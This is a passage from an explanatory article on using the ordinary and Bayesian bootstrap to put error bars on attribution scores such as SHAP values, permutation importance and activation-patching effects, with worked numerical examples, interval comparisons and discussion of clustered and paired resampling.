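# Bootstrap and Bayesian bootstrap uncertainty for attribution estimates

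## What an attribution score estimates and where its error comes from

An attribution score is a number that estimates how much something that may have contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction, or to the average of many predictions, is responsible for it. Most work on attribution concerns three kinds of contributor: the features of an input (an applicant's savings, a pixel, a word), the internal components of the model (a neuron, a layer, a connection between two parts), and the examples in the training data. Separate research communities developed the methods for each. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the methods differ more in what they score than in how they work, since all of them perturb something, take a gradient or fit a linear approximation.

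Attribution scores are estimates, though they are usually reported as bare numbers or a ranked list. They are computed from a limited number of inputs, often with a randomised approximation, and from a model that would have been different after another training run. Resampling methods, of which the bootstrap is the best known, recompute a score many times on altered versions of the data and use the spread of the results to estimate its error. How accurate this error estimate is depends on what the score is estimating and which sources of error the resampling captures.

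### Features, components and training examples

Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), one of the most common feature attribution methods, gives each of the applicant's features a share of the refusal. To score savings, the software picks a subset of the other features and sets them to the applicant's values. It takes the remaining values, including savings, from another person's record in a "background" dataset. It runs the model, changes savings to the applicant's value, and runs the model again. The SHAP value is the average change in output over background records and all subsets of the other features, weighted so that every subset size counts equally. With 16 features, there are 32,768 subsets for each feature, so the software uses a sample of them.

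The sampling can change which features rank highest. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained one confident refusal from a German credit dataset twice, using the same model and applicant. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest.

Permutation importance scores a feature by how much a model's loss increases when the feature's values are made uninformative. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who fits a random forest to 60% of a heart-disease dataset of 918 patients and keeps the other 367 or so for testing. For each test patient, she replaces the cholesterol value with a random draw and records how much the forest's loss increases.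 The average increase is the importance of cholesterol. Leo Breiman's original 2001 version shuffles the column, which can be highly misleading when features depend on one another, according to *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019). The researcher therefore draws values that fit the patient's other features.

For internal components the standard experiment is activation patching. Take a small language model, GPT-2 small, and a prompt that it should continue with a year later than the one in the text. One runs the model on this clean prompt and records how strongly it prefers later years. Then one runs it again on the same prompt, but overwrites a single component's activation with the value it takes on a corrupted prompt, say one with a different year. The change in the output is that component's score on that prompt. (Researchers go on to assemble the high-scoring components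 into "circuits", which bring troubles of their own.)

The oldest way to score a training example is to delete it, train again, and see how the loss on a test input changes. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that scoring every example in a set of 1,000 this way requires training 1,001 models. That count assumes training is deterministic. If it isn't, one has to repeat every run under several random seeds and average the results. With 50 seeds, scoring 50 examples would take 50 runs on the full data and 50 for each deletion, or 2,550 in total.

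### The common form

All of these procedures average something. Write S(e, x) for the score of a feature, component or training example e on a single unit x. The target quantity is the mean of that score over the whole distribution from which the units come:

θ(e) = E[S(e, x)]

The reported score is the average over the n units that somebody happened to draw:

θ̂(e) = (1/n) · [S(e, x₁) + S(e, x₂) + … + S(e, xₙ)]

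In permutation importance, the unit is a test patient. In activation patching, it is a pair of clean and corrupted prompts, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) defines the target and its estimate for that case in this way. In a SHAP explanation for a single loan applicant, the unit is a background record, because the applicant is fixed and the SHAP value is a mean over background records. When the score measures the effect of deleting a training example, the unit can be a test input, or a training seed if only one prediction is of interest.

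The error in θ̂(e) as an estimate of θ(e) depends on how much S varies from unit to unit. Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching scores for the connections in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean) was often about 0.5. The typical error of an average over n independent prompts is proportional to 1/√n, so for such a connection it would be about 5% of the mean with 100 prompts and 2.5% with 400.

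### Where the error comes from

The formula includes only the error from randomly sampling inputs, which is the only error that more inputs reliably reduce. The score also varies with random approximation inside the attribution algorithm, the model's training data, the seed of the training run, and the analyst's choices.

Permutation importance varies with the random shuffle, so *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on an R package for feature importance, recommends repeating the shuffle several times. Using more test inputs also reduces this variation, provided that each input gets its own random draws. The choice of test inputs is probably a larger source of error than the shuffle; *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) reports that it contributes more variance.

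Explaining more applicants does not reduce the error in a single applicant's SHAP explanation. Hwang and colleagues redrew 100 background records five times on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. With a transformer model, the feature that ranked first on average did so in only 70% of the runs, though uncontrolled sampling of feature subsets may have added to the variation. Using more background records and more subsets would reduce this error but require more computation. If an analyst explains ten thousand applicants against the same 100 records, all the explanations share the error from that draw of records, and averaging them will not remove it.

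Some shortcuts also introduce systematic error. Exact patching needs extra runs of the model for every connection and every prompt, so researchers often estimate the effect from a gradient instead. In the comparison by Méloux and colleagues, the gradient scores often had coefficients of variation above 1, and their means were generally lower than those from exact patching. Using more prompts makes the average gradient score more stable but does not remove this bias.

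A larger test set also does not reduce the variation that comes from training the model. A forest grown on a different sample of patients would rely on cholesterol to a different degree. Molnar and colleagues call this learner variance, and estimating it requires fitting the model more than once.

Attribution scores can change with the training seed even when the training data stay the same, because the seed sets the initial weights, the data order and any other random choices in the run. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights, only the data order, or only the dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Models of nearly equal accuracy could still differ in which features scored highest on inputs where they gave the same answer. On tabular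 data, the initial weights generally caused the most disagreement. The problem is worse when attributing predictions to training examples instead of features. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that noise from the initial weights and batch composition often overshadows the influence of an individual example.

Experiments are needed to tell which of these errors is largest. When Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the explainer's seed separately, the training seed generally caused more disagreement on datasets of 392 and 988 people, and the explainer's seed caused more on datasets of about 45,000.

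An attribution score also depends on the analyst's choices. A SHAP value depends on the background dataset, a patching score on the corruption, and every score on the metric that measures the output. Changing one of these choices changes θ(e) itself, so more data will not make the answers converge. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding noise to the model's input representations and found that the set of important components shifted with the strength of the noise. They count this as a change in the experimental question, which seems right.

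Such a choice can also make a score look more trustworthy than it is. One popular way to make SHAP scores more stable is to replace the background records with a few cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. On the large credit dataset, however, it also put the scores three to eight times as far from a full-background reference as randomly drawn records did, so the more consistent scores were estimates of a different quantity.

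### This model or the population

"How important is cholesterol?" can mean how much this particular forest relies on cholesterol, or how much information cholesterol carries about heart disease in the population the patients came from. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) calls studying the first model auditing and studying the second scientific inquiry. For example, an auditor asks how a given climate model depends on CO2 emissions, while a scientist asks how emissions explain the temperature of the Earth's surface.

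*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a feature matters to the model but is unrelated to the outcome. Let the outcome y and the feature x₁ be independent standard normal variables, let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁, and let the model predict x₁ − x₂. The prediction is always zero, so its expected squared error is 1, the variance of y. After shuffling only x₁, the prediction is the difference of two independent standard normals, which has variance 2, and the expected squared error rises to 3. The permutation importance of x₁ is therefore 2, although x₁ is independent of y. That number is correct as a statement about the model, and resampling the test data would give a reasonable interval around it.

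The model is contrived, but Ewald and colleagues got a similar result from an ordinary fit. They simulated 10,000 observations and trained a linear model that explained over 99% of the variance in the test data. The model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, where x₁ and x₂ were nearly identical features unrelated to the outcome. Permutation importance rated both as relevant. Permutation importance also missed a third feature that was informative about the outcome, presumably because the model relied on a noisy copy of that feature instead.

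Molnar and colleagues also consider the average importance over all the models that the same learning algorithm would produce from fresh training samples, a target between the fitted model and the population. Intervals for one fixed model ignore the variation across these models, called learner variance, and Molnar and colleagues conclude that such intervals cannot be generalised to the process that generated the data. Averaging over refits accounts for learner variance but does not remove systematic bias, such as the bias from an interaction that the learner misses in every refit. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, identify a related problem for averages of absolute or squared SHAP values. Substituting a fitted model for the unknown true regression function introduces bias that invalidates the usual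 intervals unless the model's error shrinks faster than 1/√n, a rate they call unattainable.

Attribution to training examples involves a similar choice. *MAGIC* (2025) predicts how one specific trained model would have behaved with different training data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats the trained model as a random draw, so deleting an example shifts the distribution of models. In activation patching, the model is normally the object of study, and "population" refers to the prompts.

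### Standard errors, intervals and coverage

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation the score would have across repeated samples. For permutation importance on a fixed model, its estimate is the standard deviation of the loss increases across test patients, divided by √n.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that, if repeated on new samples, would produce ranges containing the target quantity 95% of the time. The 95% is the success rate of the procedure, not the probability that a particular range contains the target. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the target with 95% probability, given the observed data. Computing it requires a model of how the data arose and a prior, which is a probability distribution for the target before the data are observed.

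Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the target. A nominal 95% interval may have only 60% coverage, either because it is too narrow or because it is centered on the wrong value. Researchers usually check coverage by simulation, where they know the target. Coverage is specific to a target. Molnar and colleagues test whether their intervals contain the average importance over refits, so good results there do not show that the intervals contain the importance in the population.

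An interval accounts only for the sources of error that were varied to compute it. Molnar and colleagues show this with partial dependence, the average prediction as one feature changes. They fitted a correctly specified linear model to 200 simulated observations and drew nominal 95% bands that allowed for uncertainty in the model's coefficients but not for the random choice of records in the average. These bands covered the target 34% of the time, while bands from refits on resampled data, which vary both, covered it 95% of the time. With 1,000 observations, the first bands' coverage was still only 35%, because the extra data shrank the bands and the omitted error at about the same rate.

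Intervals can also omit error that arises before the model is fitted, such as error from imputing missing data. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) removed up to 40% of the values in simulated datasets, imputed them, and computed intervals for permutation importance, SHAP importance and partial dependence. When they imputed each missing value only once, the intervals were too narrow because the imputed values were treated as observations. When they used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with values that can differ, coverage was close to the nominal 95% in most cases.

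## The ordinary bootstrap: drawing with replacement and forming an interval

An analyst who wants the standard error of a score normally has only one sample. A formula gives the standard error of a plain average, but there is often no convenient formula for a median, a correlation or a ratio of two scores. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, handles all of these in the same way. The analyst treats the sample as if it were the population and draws new samples from it.

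### The algorithm

Suppose a researcher patches one component of a language model on ten independent prompts and gets these attribution scores:

0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.0, 0.6, −0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.2, 1.0

They add up to 4.0, so the estimate θ̂ is 0.40. The procedure in Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, then runs as follows.

1. Give each of the n observed units probability 1/n.
2. Draw n units with replacement, so that a unit can come up several times or not at all.
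3. Recompute the estimate on the drawn units. The result is one replicate, θ̂*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B replicates.

One draw might be 0.4, 1.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, −0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, with a mean of 0.38. Ignoring order, there are 92,378 different draws of ten from ten, so a computer could go through them all. Larger samples have too many possible draws for that, so analysts take a random selection, commonly 1,000 to 10,000 (a later section covers how large this number, B, must be).

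The same procedure can be written without drawing anything, as Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification*, do. Let Cᵢ be the number of times unit i comes up. The counts follow a multinomial distribution, the distribution of n balls thrown at random into n equally likely boxes:

(C₁, …, Cₙ) ~ Multinomial(n; 1/n, …, 1/n), wᵢ = Cᵢ/n, θ̂* = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

The last expression is for a mean; other estimates use the same weights in their own way. In the draw above, the ten counts are 1, 3, 2, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1. The weights are those counts divided by ten, and the weighted sum is again 0.38. Each weight averages 1/n and has variance (n − 1)/n³, which for ten units means an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.095. A given prompt gets weight zero in about 35% of replicates. (The Bayesian bootstrap replaces these lumpy weights with continuous ones from a Dirichlet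 distribution.)

For a mean, we can calculate the spread of the replicates exactly. The squared deviations of the ten scores from 0.40 add up to 1.40.

- Textbook standard error: √(1.40/9/10) = √0.0156 = 0.125
- Bootstrap standard error: √(1.40/10/10) = √0.0140 = 0.118

The bootstrap figure is smaller by a factor of √(9/10) because the bootstrap treats the ten scores as a complete population, so the variance has 10 in the denominator instead of 9. The difference vanishes as n grows, and the section on small samples covers the corrections.

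So for a plain mean, the bootstrap gives nearly the textbook standard error, slightly too low, and takes a thousand times the computation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers it unnecessary for average benchmark scores unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. That is fair for the standard error, but the better intervals below also use the shape of the replicates' distribution.

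### Why the replicates are informative

The researcher wants to know the distribution of the error, θ̂ − θ, but she cannot observe it because θ is unknown. When she resamples, the ten scores are the population and their mean, θ̂ = 0.40, is known, so she can compute the error of every replicate, θ̂* − θ̂. The bootstrap uses the distribution of these errors in place of the distribution of θ̂ − θ.

Efron argues that the substitution would be exactly right if the population looked like the sample, and that the sample is a central candidate among the populations that could have produced it. For a mean, the substitution only has to get the population variance about right, because the variance of the error is the population variance divided by n. The bootstrap uses 0.14 for the population variance, and the quality of that estimate doesn't depend on whether the population mean is 0.2 or 0.6.

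The replicates centre on the estimate rather than the target. If the ten prompts happened to give unusually high scores, the replicates will centre on a value that is too high, and drawing more of them will not correct this. In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) therefore recommends the method for judging an estimate's uncertainty rather than for improving the estimate.

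For smooth statistics, the two error distributions provably converge as n grows. A statistic is smooth in this sense if it behaves approximately like an average, with each unit making a small, separate contribution. Means, correlations and most ratios are smooth, but the maximum is not. In the example, 65% of replicates contain the score 1.0 and so have a maximum of exactly 1.0, which is no use for estimating how far the sample maximum lies from the population maximum.

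Convergence does not guarantee an accurate estimate from a given small sample. Efron drew 200 samples of 13 normal values and used the bootstrap on each to estimate the average absolute error of the sample median. The estimates averaged 1.01 in scaled units, compared with a true value of 0.95. But they varied between samples with a standard deviation of 0.31, so a researcher with only one sample could easily have been a third too high or too low.

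### Five ways to form an interval

Let se* be the standard deviation of the replicates and q(p) the value below which a share p of them falls. The 95% intervals in common use are these:

| Interval | Limits | What it corrects | Drawback | Second-order accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-error | θ̂ ± 1.96 · se* | Nothing; it is always symmetric | Ignores bias and skewness | No |
| Percentile | q(0.025) to q(0.975) | Part of the skewness | Counts any bias twice | No |
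| Basic | 2θ̂ − q(0.975) to 2θ̂ − q(0.025) | Constant bias | Leans the wrong way for skewed data | No |
| Studentized (bootstrap-t) | θ̂ − t*(0.975) · se to θ̂ − t*(0.025) · se | Bias and skewness | Needs a standard error for every replicate; can be unstable | Yes |
| BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) | q(α₁) to q(α₂) | Bias, skewness and the choice of scale | Needs many replicates and n extra computations | Yes |

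"Second-order accurate" means that the error in one-sided coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the others. One-sided coverage matters because errors at the two ends can cancel in the two-sided figure. An interval that lies too low in 4% of samples and too high in 1% has exactly 95% coverage, but it is misleading about where the target is.

For the ten scores, the standard-error, percentile and basic intervals are all 0.17 to 0.63, because the scores are almost symmetric around their mean. The intervals differ when the replicates have a long tail, which may happen if a component matters a great deal on a few prompts and hardly at all on the rest.

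Paciorek, Stone and Wehner (2018), in *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather*, argue that if the bootstrap distribution has a long right tail, the estimate can be much larger than the target, so the target may be much smaller than the estimate. Reading the same histogram as a distribution for the target would lead to the opposite conclusion. Their reasoning favours the basic interval, which is the percentile interval reflected about the estimate. In Hesterberg's example of telephone repair times with a mean of 16.5, the percentile interval is 10.1 to 25.4 and the basic interval is 7.6 to 22.9.

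Yet Hesterberg calls the basic interval almost the worst of everything, and for the mean of skewed data he is right. The reflection is valid only if the errors have the same distribution whatever the target is, which isn't true of skewed data. A sample that misses the long right tail has too low a mean and too low a standard deviation, so the interval has to extend many of these undersized standard errors to the right. The correct interval is even more asymmetric than the percentile interval, which makes only about a third of the needed adjustment. If the asymmetry came from a constant bias in the estimate, the basic interval would be the better one. The histogram of replicates looks much the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires further information.

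The studentized interval gets it by computing a standard error for each replicate, se*ᵦ, and from that a t-statistic:

t* = (θ̂* − θ̂) / se*ᵦ

The bootstrap-t interval then uses the quantiles of t* where the standard-error interval uses ±1.96. In the table, se is the standard error from the original sample. For a mean, this takes little extra computation, since each replicate's standard error comes from the usual formula. An estimate without a formula needs a second bootstrap inside each replicate, so 1,000 replicates with 50 inner replicates each require 51,000 recomputations. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, also warn that the method can produce very long intervals, since a replicate with a tiny standard error gives a very large t*.

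BCa keeps the percentiles of the replicates but chooses different ones. Each nominal level p, with normal quantile z (−1.96 for the lower limit, 1.96 for the upper), becomes

α = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The bias correction z₀ is the normal quantile of the share of replicates that fall below θ̂; if half do, it is zero. The acceleration a measures how fast the standard error changes as the target changes. To estimate it, leave out each unit in turn, let dᵢ be the average of the n leave-one-out estimates minus the one without unit i, and compute

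a = Σdᵢ³ / (6 · (Σdᵢ²)^1.5)

For a mean, dᵢ is proportional to the unit's deviation from the mean, so the acceleration in the example is a = 0.060 / (6 × 1.40^1.5) = 0.006. The bias correction is also about 0.006 if half of the replicates equal to 0.40 are counted as below it. BCa then uses the 2.7th and 97.7th percentiles, and neither limit moves by more than about 0.01.

The correction can be much larger. DiCiccio and Efron took blood-cell counts from 20 HIV patients before and after treatment and estimated the largest eigenvalue of the counts' covariance matrix, a measure of spread, at 1.68. They simulated 2,000 replicates from a fitted normal distribution, and 1,179 fell below the estimate, which gives z₀ = 0.226. With a = 0.105, the 90% BCa interval ran from the 15.7th to the 99.5th percentile of the replicates, or 1.10 to 3.18. The standard-error interval was 0.80 to 2.55. A BCa interval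 for the logarithm of the eigenvalue would have had the logarithms of 1.10 and 3.18 as its limits. The standard-error, basic and studentized intervals lack this property.

Hesterberg's simulations illustrate the practical value of second-order accuracy. He drew samples from an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, and found how large n must be before each end of a 95% interval for the mean misses between 2.25% and 2.75% of the time. The studentized interval needed 101 observations, the percentile interval 2,383, a standard-error interval (with a t multiplier) about 5,000, and the basic interval over 8,000. He did not include BCa in the comparison. DiCiccio and Efron report that the small-sample gains have been less striking when one resamples the data without assuming a parametric model, as is usual with attribution scores. For an average score over prompts, the studentized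 interval still seems the best default, since it takes little compute and has the strongest supporting evidence. BCa is the natural choice when no standard error formula exists.

### What counts as one unit

Every formula so far assumes that the n units are independent. Hesterberg's general rule is to resample in the way the data were drawn. If a researcher collects texts and scores every token, the units are texts, so the bootstrap has to draw whole texts with all their tokens. Similarly, images of one patient stay together, as do prompts made from one template. In terms of weights, each template gets a multinomial count that all its prompts share.

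Take ten sentence templates, each filled in with 50 different sets of names, for 500 prompts. Let the scores have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation σ of 0.40, and let ρ be the correlation between two scores from the same template. Miller gives a formula for the standard error with clustered data, which adds up the products of deviations for all pairs within a cluster. With equal clusters of m units, each unit has m − 1 partners, and the squared standard error becomes

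SE² = (σ²/n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. If ρ is 0.2, it is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 500 prompts carry as much information as 500/10.8, or about 46, independent ones. Treating them as 500 independent units gives a standard error of 0.40/√500 = 0.018, but the correct standard error is √10.8 ≈ 3.3 times as large.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Correct standard error | Correct 95% interval | Coverage if treated as 500 units |
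|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 0.033 | 0.33 to 0.47 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 10.8 | 0.059 | 0.28 to 0.52 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 0.090 | 0.22 to 0.58 | 30% |
| 1 | 50 | 0.126 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 22% |

The table uses normal approximations. Even a correlation of 0.05 cuts the coverage to 71%. With ρ = 0.2, going from 500 prompts to 5,000 from the same templates lowers the standard error only from 0.059 to 0.057. A bootstrap over templates has only ten templates to draw from, so it has the small-sample problems of the ten-score example.

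Correlations of this size occur in real benchmark results, on which Miller compared the clustered and naive standard errors. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a ρ of about 0.28 under the design effect formula. These are scores for correct answers, and attribution scores may be more or less strongly correlated within a template, so ρ has to be estimated from the attribution scores themselves.

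Economists have studied clustered data at length, mostly in regressions. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) notes that drawing whole clusters, which it calls the "pairs cluster bootstrap", works for a wide variety of models. It usually favors the wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly changes the signs of residuals cluster by cluster, but that method works only for regression models. Most attribution scores are not regression coefficients, so drawing whole clusters is the remaining option for them.

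The right unit to resample also depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. If she cares only about these ten templates, she should keep all ten in every replicate and resample prompts within each template. With ρ = 0.2 the standard error is then 0.016, even smaller than the naive one. That standard error is valid for these ten templates, but a claim about how the component behaves on "prompts of this kind" needs the wider interval.

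### Comparing two scores

Suppose a second component, scored on the same ten prompts, gets 0.7, 0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.5, −0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 1.0. Its mean is 0.30 and its bootstrap standard error is 0.116. The two components' separate intervals largely overlap, so a reader might conclude that the difference of 0.10 is noise. Resampling the two sets of scores independently would support that conclusion, giving a standard error for the difference of √(0.118² + 0.116²) = 0.166 and an interval of −0.22 to 0.42.

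But prompts that give a high score to one component also give a high score to the other. On each prompt, the first component's score exceeds the second's by 0, 0.1 or 0.2. If every replicate uses the same draw of prompts for both components, the shared variation cancels, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.06)/10 = 0.024. The interval is 0.05 to 0.15, which excludes zero. In general, with r the correlation between the two sets of scores,

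SE²(difference) = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂

The correlation r in this example is 0.98, far higher than usual. With equal standard errors and r = 0.5, pairing would halve the variance. If r were negative, pairing would correctly widen the interval.

Separate error bars cannot replace this calculation, because they contain no information about r. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes this point about leaderboards, where in general no single error bar per model works for all the comparisons among models. The same is true of a bar chart of components or features. It is also true within a single score that is a ratio, such as a component's share of the total effect, so the numerator and denominator have to come from the same draw.

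Clustering and pairing often occur together. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured whether fine-tuning had changed models' behavior, using 30 questions on each of two topics and six paraphrases of each question. Kaplan compared the two models' answers paraphrase by paraphrase, then resampled whole questions 10,000 times. To check the intervals, Kaplan also compared each of 40 model configurations with itself, using two independent sets of answers, so the true difference was zero. The 95% intervals excluded zero in two of the 40 cases on one topic and one of 40 on the other; about two would be expected by chance on each topic. This check covers randomness in the models' answers but not in the choice of questions, because both sets of answers were to the same questions.

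Software for these steps is now easy to find. The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) resamples whole clusters, bootstraps paired differences and offers percentile and BCa intervals. The user has to supply the column that identifies the clusters, and nothing in a table with one row per prompt shows when that column is missing.

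## The Bayesian bootstrap: random weights on every observation

The ordinary bootstrap leaves some units out of almost every replicate. In *The Bayesian Bootstrap* (1981), Donald Rubin proposed a smoother alternative that keeps every unit in every replicate and randomly varies its weight. The computation is almost the same, but Rubin derived the replicates as draws from a posterior distribution, the probability distribution of the target quantity given the data. A range that holds 95% of the replicates is therefore a 95% credible interval.

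### Drawing the weights

The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw n independent numbers e₁, …, eₙ from the exponential distribution with mean 1. (Software can do this by taking −ln U, where U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1.)
2. Divide each number by the sum of all n, so that wᵢ = eᵢ / (e₁ + … + eₙ).
3. Compute the attribution score on the data with these weights. The result is one replicate.
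4. Repeat until there are B replicates.

The weights follow the Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution, which is uniform over all sets of n positive numbers that add up to 1. With three units, drawing the weights is like picking a point uniformly at random inside a triangle.

Here is one draw for the ten patching scores of the previous section:

| Prompt | Score x | Exponential number e | Weight w | w · x |
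|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.192 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 2.41 | 0.254 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.071 | 0.042 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 0.52 | 0.055 | −0.011 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1.13 | 0.119 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.099 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.36 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

The exponential numbers add up to 9.50. The last column adds up to 0.30, which is the replicate. The replicate is below the estimate of 0.40 mainly because the fourth prompt, which has a score of zero, happened to get a quarter of the weight.

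For a mean, we can again calculate the spread of the replicates without simulating. Each weight has mean 1/n and variance (n − 1)/(n²(n + 1)). Any two weights have covariance −1/(n²(n + 1)), because a larger weight on one prompt leaves less for the others. Write dᵢ for the deviation of score i from the mean. The replicate's error is then Σwᵢdᵢ, and its variance is

Var(θ̂*) = [(n − 1) · Σdᵢ² − Σ dᵢdⱼ] / (n²(n + 1)),

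where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. The deviations add up to zero, so that second sum equals −Σdᵢ², and the bracket reduces to n · Σdᵢ². With V = Σdᵢ²/n, the standard deviation of the replicates is

√(V/(n + 1)) = √(0.14/11) = 0.113

The ordinary bootstrap has n in place of n + 1 and gives 0.118. The 95% credible interval is about 0.18 to 0.62, a hundredth narrower at each end than the ordinary bootstrap's interval. (The next section compares how often the two kinds of interval contain the target.)

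Some attribution functions have no argument for weights. The R package *bayesboot* (Bååth, 2016) also accepts these functions and gives them a dataset resampled with the units' Dirichlet weights as selection probabilities. The resample has to be much larger than n, because drawing m units this way multiplies the variance of a mean by 1 + n/m. With m = n, the variance doubles, and the standard deviation in the example rises from 0.113 to 0.160. With m = 1,000, the standard deviation rises by only half a percent.

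### Why the replicates are draws from a posterior

The derivation begins with a list of every value that a score could take. The list is finite, since computers and instruments record numbers to a fixed precision. Let p_J be the share of the population with the J-th value and n_J the number of times it occurs in the sample. Aitkin (2008), in *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference*, sets out the steps. The sample counts are multinomial, so the likelihood is proportional to the product of p_J^(n_J). A Dirichlet prior is proportional to the product of p_J^(a_J − 1), and multiplying the two gives a posterior proportional to

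∏ p_J^(n_J + a_J − 1)

Each a_J therefore works like a number of earlier observations of that value. Rubin's method sets every a_J to zero, which makes the prior proportional to ∏ 1/p_J. This prior is improper (its total probability is infinite), but the posterior on the observed values is proper. For a value that occurs once, the exponent is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so if all n scores are different, the posterior is the flat Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution over the possible weights. For a value that does not occur in the sample, the exponent is −1, and the posterior has an infinite spike where that value's share is zero. In practice, this gives unobserved values probability zero.

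A value that occurs k times gets a Dirichlet parameter of k. Giving each of the k units its own exponential number has the same effect, so the analyst can ignore ties. Aitkin applies the method to the incomes of 40 families, which take only 30 different values. The mean is 67.1, in hundreds of 1962 dollars, with a 95% credible interval of 60.6 to 74.2, close to the t-interval of 60.0 to 74.2. The same draws of weights give an interval for any other summary of the incomes. For the variance, the credible interval is 308 to 708, whereas the standard formula for normal data gives 336 to 826. In attribution, an analyst can use one set of draws for a component's mean score, its median score and its lead over another component.

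The same weights arise as a limiting case of the Dirichlet process, a prior for an entire unknown distribution that Ferguson (1973), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*, introduced. The process has two ingredients: a guess at the distribution, and a number a that expresses how many observations the guess is worth. After n observations, the expected distribution is a mixture that gives the guess a share of a/(a + n) and the data the rest. If the guess has mean m₀ and variance V₀, the posterior for the mean has the following centre and variance, according to Hjort (1991), in *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping*:

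centre = (a·m₀ + n·x̄) / (a + n)

variance = [a·V₀/(a + n) + n·V/(a + n) + a·n·(x̄ − m₀)²/(a + n)²] / (n + a + 1)

Suppose the researcher's prior guess is that the component has no effect on average, with a variance of 0.25 across prompts, and that this guess gets the weight of two prompts (a = 2). The centre then moves from 0.40 to 0.33, and the standard deviation rises slightly, from 0.113 to 0.118, because the guess and the data disagree. As a approaches zero, the posterior approaches Rubin's, which has variance V/(n + 1).

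Lopes and colleagues describe this limit as a diffuse prior that lets the data determine the result. The data do determine the posterior, but the prior is far from neutral. When a is tiny, a distribution drawn from the Dirichlet process puts nearly all its probability on a single value. Observing several values rules this out, but the posterior still gives no probability to values between or beyond those observed.

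A third derivation needs no prior. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, start from the idea that uncertainty about a target comes from missing observations, since anyone who had seen the whole population could compute the target. They therefore fill in the missing observations at random. For the ten scores, this can be done with a Pólya urn, where each score drawn is returned together with a copy. If the first draw is 0.9, that score has probability 2/11 of being drawn next, while each of the others has 1/11. As the draws continue indefinitely, the shares of the ten scores settle at random values that follow the Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution.

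In Efron's ordinary bootstrap the urn never changes, and a replicate is an estimate that another sample might have given. The draws from the Pólya urn instead extend the original ten scores, which stay in the data, so a replicate is a possible value of the target.

### Weights in attribution measures

For activation patching, the weighted score is a weighted mean of the effects on individual prompts. Each pair of a clean and a corrupted prompt needs one weight. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports percentile intervals for patching from resampling whole pairs, which is the right unit here too. If the prompts come from templates, all the prompts from one template share an exponential number, just as they share a count in the ordinary bootstrap.

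Ratios take slightly more care. To measure how well a circuit accounts for a model's behaviour, *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a paper on language models that process audio, uses a faithfulness score:

faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

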